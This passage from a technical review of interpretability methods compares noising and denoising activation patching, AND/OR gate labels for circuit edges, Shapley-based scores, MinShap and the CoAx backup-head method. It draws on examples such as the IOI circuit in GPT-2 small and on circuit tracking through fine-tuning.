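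The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If noising keeps 100 edges and denoising keeps 60, at least 40 edges must be labelled AND, whatever the network computes. Chen and colleagues fixed the noising circuit at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. Their measure of mislabelling was acceptable when the two sizes were about equal, so they match the sizes. But two circuits of exactly equal size always produce the same number of AND and OR edges, because each has as many edges that the other lacks, so the counts can't show which kind of gate is more common.

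### Completeness, stability and faithfulness

Chen and colleagues also build a combined circuit by scoring each edge under both noising and denoising. They judge completeness by removing a circuit from the model and measuring how much performance falls. A circuit with only one of the two edges into an OR gate is incomplete, because the other edge maintains the behaviour after the circuit is removed. On IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task, removing the combined circuit reduced performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The difference was largest for EAP, which misses both edges of an OR gate under noising.

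The combined circuits were also more stable. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. The table shows how many fewer edges differed, on average, between combined circuits than between noising circuits on the IOI task.

| Edges in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
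| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The gain grows with circuit size, but relative to the number of edges it stays at about 2–3% for ACDC and 8–10% for EdgePruning. Chen and colleagues report only these differences, so the share of the instability that disappeared is unclear. They attribute the gain to recovering complete OR gates. For EdgePruning, the gain could also come from averaging two separately trained masks to make the combined mask, since averaging reduces random variation by itself. Averaging two noising masks from different seeds would be a useful control.

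Combined circuits were not clearly better on faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's output when it runs alone. With ACDC and EdgePruning, they were about as faithful as noising circuits, and denoising circuits were less faithful. Combining improved faithfulness noticeably only with EAP. This is because one edge of an OR gate is enough to reproduce its output, so adding the second edge improves completeness but not faithfulness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show an advantage over existing circuits.

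### Where the gate labels fail

ACDC can mislabel even a perfect two-input AND gate. Under noising, it finds both edges. Under denoising, it restores the first input and leaves it restored because the output doesn't change. Restoring the second input then changes the output, so ACDC keeps that edge. The second edge therefore appears in both circuits and gets the ADDER label, while the first gets the AND label. Chen and colleagues describe this partial recovery in their appendix, but their labelling rule doesn't correct for it.

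Thresholds cause trouble in two ways. One is the cut-off for keeping an edge. With D = 0.2 and Z = 0.6, a cut-off of 0.1 gives the label ADDER, 0.3 gives AND, and 0.7 gives no label. The other is a threshold inside the network. Chen and colleagues build their gates from two heads that each output 1 and a function m of their sum x:

AND: m(x) = ReLU(x − 1)

OR: m(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With three heads and m(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2), the output is 1 when at least two heads are active. This is the two-out-of-three circuit, in which patching any one head alone has zero effect. EAP would find none of its edges in either direction. ACDC would find the same two edges in both directions if it tested the edges in the same order each time, and would label them ADDER.

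The method also labels every connection in the copying chain as ADDER, since each has a large effect in both directions. The two-edge test wouldn't reveal the overlap, because it compares only edges into the same receiver and each component in the chain has just one input.

Harmful components are also a problem, because a change in the output distribution has no sign. If we applied the labels to heads, head 9.6 would count as ADDER, although it helps in the corrupted run and hurts in the clean one. Negative name mover 10.7, whose harm depends strongly on other heads, would also count as ADDER.

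Still, the labels reflect some of the known structure of the IOI circuit. In the circuits that ACDC found, AND edges into a component usually come from heads with different roles. For example, an induction head receives them from a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. OR edges mostly come from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

### Tracking gates through fine-tuning

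Gate labels are useful when a model must change on one task and stay the same on another. If the change requires removing A and the task to be preserved needs A OR B, keeping B satisfies both goals. If the preserved task needs A AND B, the goals conflict. *CLUE* (2025) applies this idea to unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a model without damaging the rest. It translates the gates into logical clauses, and a solver sorts the components into those to change, those to protect and those in conflict.

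Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed such circuits through fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They extracted circuits at up to 20 points in each of ten passes through the training data, and added up the changes in the effects of all edges. Attention changed more than the MLPs. The normalised change was 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for MLPs on a task of continuing repeated text, and 1.20 and 0.41 on a factual task. Circuits changed even when they used only examples that the model already answered correctly.

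The total adds changes in effect size, so it doesn't show how often an AND edge became an OR edge. The conflict measure uses the gates, but simplifies them by converting every ADDER into an AND or an OR.

*Navigating by Old Maps* also tests whether a circuit found before training is a good guide to which components to train. For unlearning the repeated-text task, training the circuit's components gave 95.5% forgetting, and training an equal number of random ones gave 95.2%. Accuracy on a separate task was 36.7% with the circuit's components and 35.9% with the random ones. The circuit had a slightly larger advantage for unlearning biological knowledge, with 73.6% forgetting against 71.6%. The paper concludes that circuits in attention change too much during training for the original circuit to be a useful guide.

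Other circuits survive post-training better. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested 189 heads that let the base version of Qwen3-4B learn from examples in its prompt to see whether they did the same in the instruction-tuned version. When the examples had symbols as labels, these heads alone did at least as well as the intact model, and removing them did as much damage as removing every head. Post-training had mainly strengthened the signals. With word labels, the influence of the examples and the influence of the words' usual meanings both grew about 2.5-fold. The experiment tested the heads as a group, so their individual roles, and any gate labels, could still have changed.

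### Reporting the whole curve

The curve g(t) shows how a component's average effect changes as more of the others become clean. It can distinguish components that have the same D and Z. An irrelevant component's curve is flat at zero, while each member of the two-out-of-three circuit has the curve 2t(1 − t), which rises from zero to 1/2 and falls back to zero.

A researcher who already samples orders for Shapley values can estimate this shape without further runs by grouping each component's marginal contributions by the size of the coalition it joined. With 400 orders and ten groups, each group would have about 40 contributions per component. If the contributions have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of each group's mean is about 0.16, so only large bends would be visible. For one head, sampling 100 coalitions at each of t = 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 takes 600 runs.

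Some evidence suggests that simple curves occur in real models. Ahmad and colleagues found nearly straight lines when they varied the core signal in true-or-false questions, although they changed one signal rather than a random selection of components. Nobody has shown that complete curves for language-model heads take only a few recognisable shapes.

Each point on the curve is an average, so even a complete curve can hide a strong interaction. Suppose the score is a × (b − c), where a, b and c are 1 when components A, B and C are clean and 0 when they are corrupted. Restoring A raises the score by 1 if only B is clean and lowers it by 1 if only C is clean. These effects cancel in the average at every t, so A has D = 0, Z = 0, a curve that is 0 everywhere and a Shapley value of 0.

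### Pairs of components

Pairwise dividends make that cancellation visible, since m({A, B}) = 1 and m({A, C}) = −1. Testing pairs also finds the hidden heads in A AND (B OR C). Corrupting B and C together destroys the score, and restoring A and B together brings it back. Which pairs matter depends on whether a researcher starts from the clean or the corrupted run, which is a good reason to test pairs from both.

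Measuring every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 joint patches per direction for each prompt pair, plus the single patches. These patches reveal every pairwise interaction at the chosen end, but they can miss a backup with two or more substitutes. In the IOI circuit, pairwise measurements distinguished the serial relationships from the negative name movers' conditional harm, even though both had direction gaps of the same sign.

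The coalition values in *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* are entropies, which measure how varied the heads' attention patterns are over 500 mathematics problems. They don't measure how a patch changes the output, so the resulting dividends don't show which heads jointly produce a behaviour.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove what single patches can miss when one component feeds another. Let a and b be the outputs of A and B, with a₀ the clean value of a, and suppose B computes b = ma + c. Patching A moves both outputs along that line, and patching B changes b while a stays at a₀. The term

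(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero in both cases. A researcher could add any multiple of it to an explanation of the network without changing a single prediction about these experiments. Denoising B does reach a state where the term matters, but the rest of the network is then corrupted too, so the result doesn't isolate A's influence.

For explanations that are polynomials of degree three or less, single patches in such a linear chain leave 30% of the dimensions untested with two components and 71% with five. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, by contrast, single patches always gave some evidence about every term in this class, but it was often very weak. In 171 of those runs, the term above was more than ten times larger in mean square under joint patching than under single patching.

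The proposed test needs four outputs. The researcher measures B's effect twice, once with A unchanged and once with A changed, each time setting B to its clean activation and then to a replacement. Because the researcher sets B in every run, B can't respond to A. When Kadu and colleagues applied the test to an S-inhibition head and a name mover, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found a small change in all eight templates. They call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

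This small interaction is compatible with the strong dependence of name movers on S-inhibition heads. When a name mover's output is not fixed, S-inhibition heads change what it writes by changing where it attends. Once the researcher fixes that output, later layers seem to use it in nearly the same way whatever the S-inhibition heads write. The four-output test can therefore locate a dependence as well as detect it.

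### The smallest contribution

*MinShap* replaces the Shapley average with the minimum of a component's marginal contributions over all contexts. This is meant to give a redundant component a score of zero, even if it helps when its substitutes are absent. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* calls this minimum "uniqueness".

The method relies on null monotonicity, which means that if a component adds nothing to one coalition, it must also add nothing to any larger coalition containing it. OR gates satisfy this condition, but an AND gate with inputs A and B doesn't, because A adds nothing alone and adds the full score once B is present. A's minimum contribution is therefore 0, the same as for an OR input, even though removing A from the intact circuit eliminates the score.

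*MinShap* proves that, when the condition holds and contributions are never negative, the minimum is zero exactly when the component adds nothing once all the others are included. In patching, that contribution is Z, so a researcher who can measure Z accurately gets the same yes-or-no answer from one patch. The minimum could still help when estimates are noisy, but patching effects are often negative, which violates the assumption that contributions never are.

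The evidence for *MinShap* comes from selecting features in statistical data. In four simulated settings with 20 features, its selections overlapped by 78–98% across repeated trials, compared with 67–74% for a method that removes one feature at a time, the statistical counterpart of noising. The paper discusses attention heads and circuits only in theory, and notes that redundancy or changes in behaviour after ablation could violate its condition. *MinShap* needs about as much computation as sampling Shapley values, though fewer orders may suffice if only a few components matter.

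### Removing a primary before its backup

A more targeted way to find backups is conditional co-ablation, which Gong and colleagues call CoAx. The researcher chooses a primary set P, measures the effect of ablating each other component, then removes P and measures again:

CoAx score of i = size of i's effect with P removed − size of i's effect with P present

In the lossy backup example, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 0.7 when the primary is gone. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a component's effect combines all its interactions with the members of P, including interactions with several members at once. With the three name movers as P, testing the other 141 heads takes 284 evaluations, about as many as measuring D and Z for every head.

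In GPT-2 small, CoAx ranked a randomly chosen head from the eight known backup name movers above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. The result depended on which heads were removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. Freezing normalization raised the original 94.1% to 98.3%, so the backups' response doesn't come from normalization alone.

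Freezing the eight top-ranked heads after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. A circuit's incompleteness is its error in predicting how the model responds to losing the name movers. Adding the top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. A simpler ranking, by effect size after the removal, reduced it more, to 0.18, but chose heads whose removal disrupted the model more on unrelated text.

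Outside this circuit, the evidence is weaker. CoAx scores agreed with a separate measure of compensation in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding heads chosen by CoAx improved circuits more than adding random heads did. Adding the CoAx heads also improved circuits more than adding each model's next-best induction heads, a stronger control, in five of the eight.

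CoAx needs a primary set, which can be hard to find. In A AND (B OR C), removing B would reveal C, but neither noising nor denoising B alone has any effect, so there is no reason to remove it first. The score also compares the sizes of effects and ignores their signs, so a head that switched from harming the output to helping it by the same amount would score zero.

### One score or the interaction itself

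Researchers who want a single complete score often need it for a later calculation. Saurez and colleagues, for example, use Shapley values as weights to combine three estimates of how strongly one head feeds another, through its query, key and value channels. They prefer weights derived from the head's total importance to arbitrary ones, and a pair of effects for each channel wouldn't supply those weights. Ranking heads for pruning also requires one number per head, though the numbers don't have to add up to a total.

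Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the interaction should stay visible because it "is not a nuisance to be eliminated". A large gap between the noising and denoising results indicates that a component's measured importance depends on the prompt or on other components, and averaging hides this. The gap's size and sign also help group heads by role. They acknowledge that these groups are easy to interpret in the IOI circuit because its heads have fairly distinct roles. In a model that spreads each function over many components, one interaction may mix several relationships.

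A list of 10,296 interactions also needs summarising before anyone can use it, and Shapley values do this by a stated rule. But that rule gives the same shares for AND and OR gates, and someone planning to remove or edit a component needs to know which gate applies.

With one component and its bypass, there is no need to choose between the mean and the gap, because reporting both preserves the noising and denoising effects. With many components, computation spent estimating averages is not available for measuring interactions. In GPT-2 small, sampling 400 orders of the heads to estimate their averages takes about 57,200 runs per prompt pair, while testing every pair of heads for interactions in both directions takes about 20,600 joint patches.
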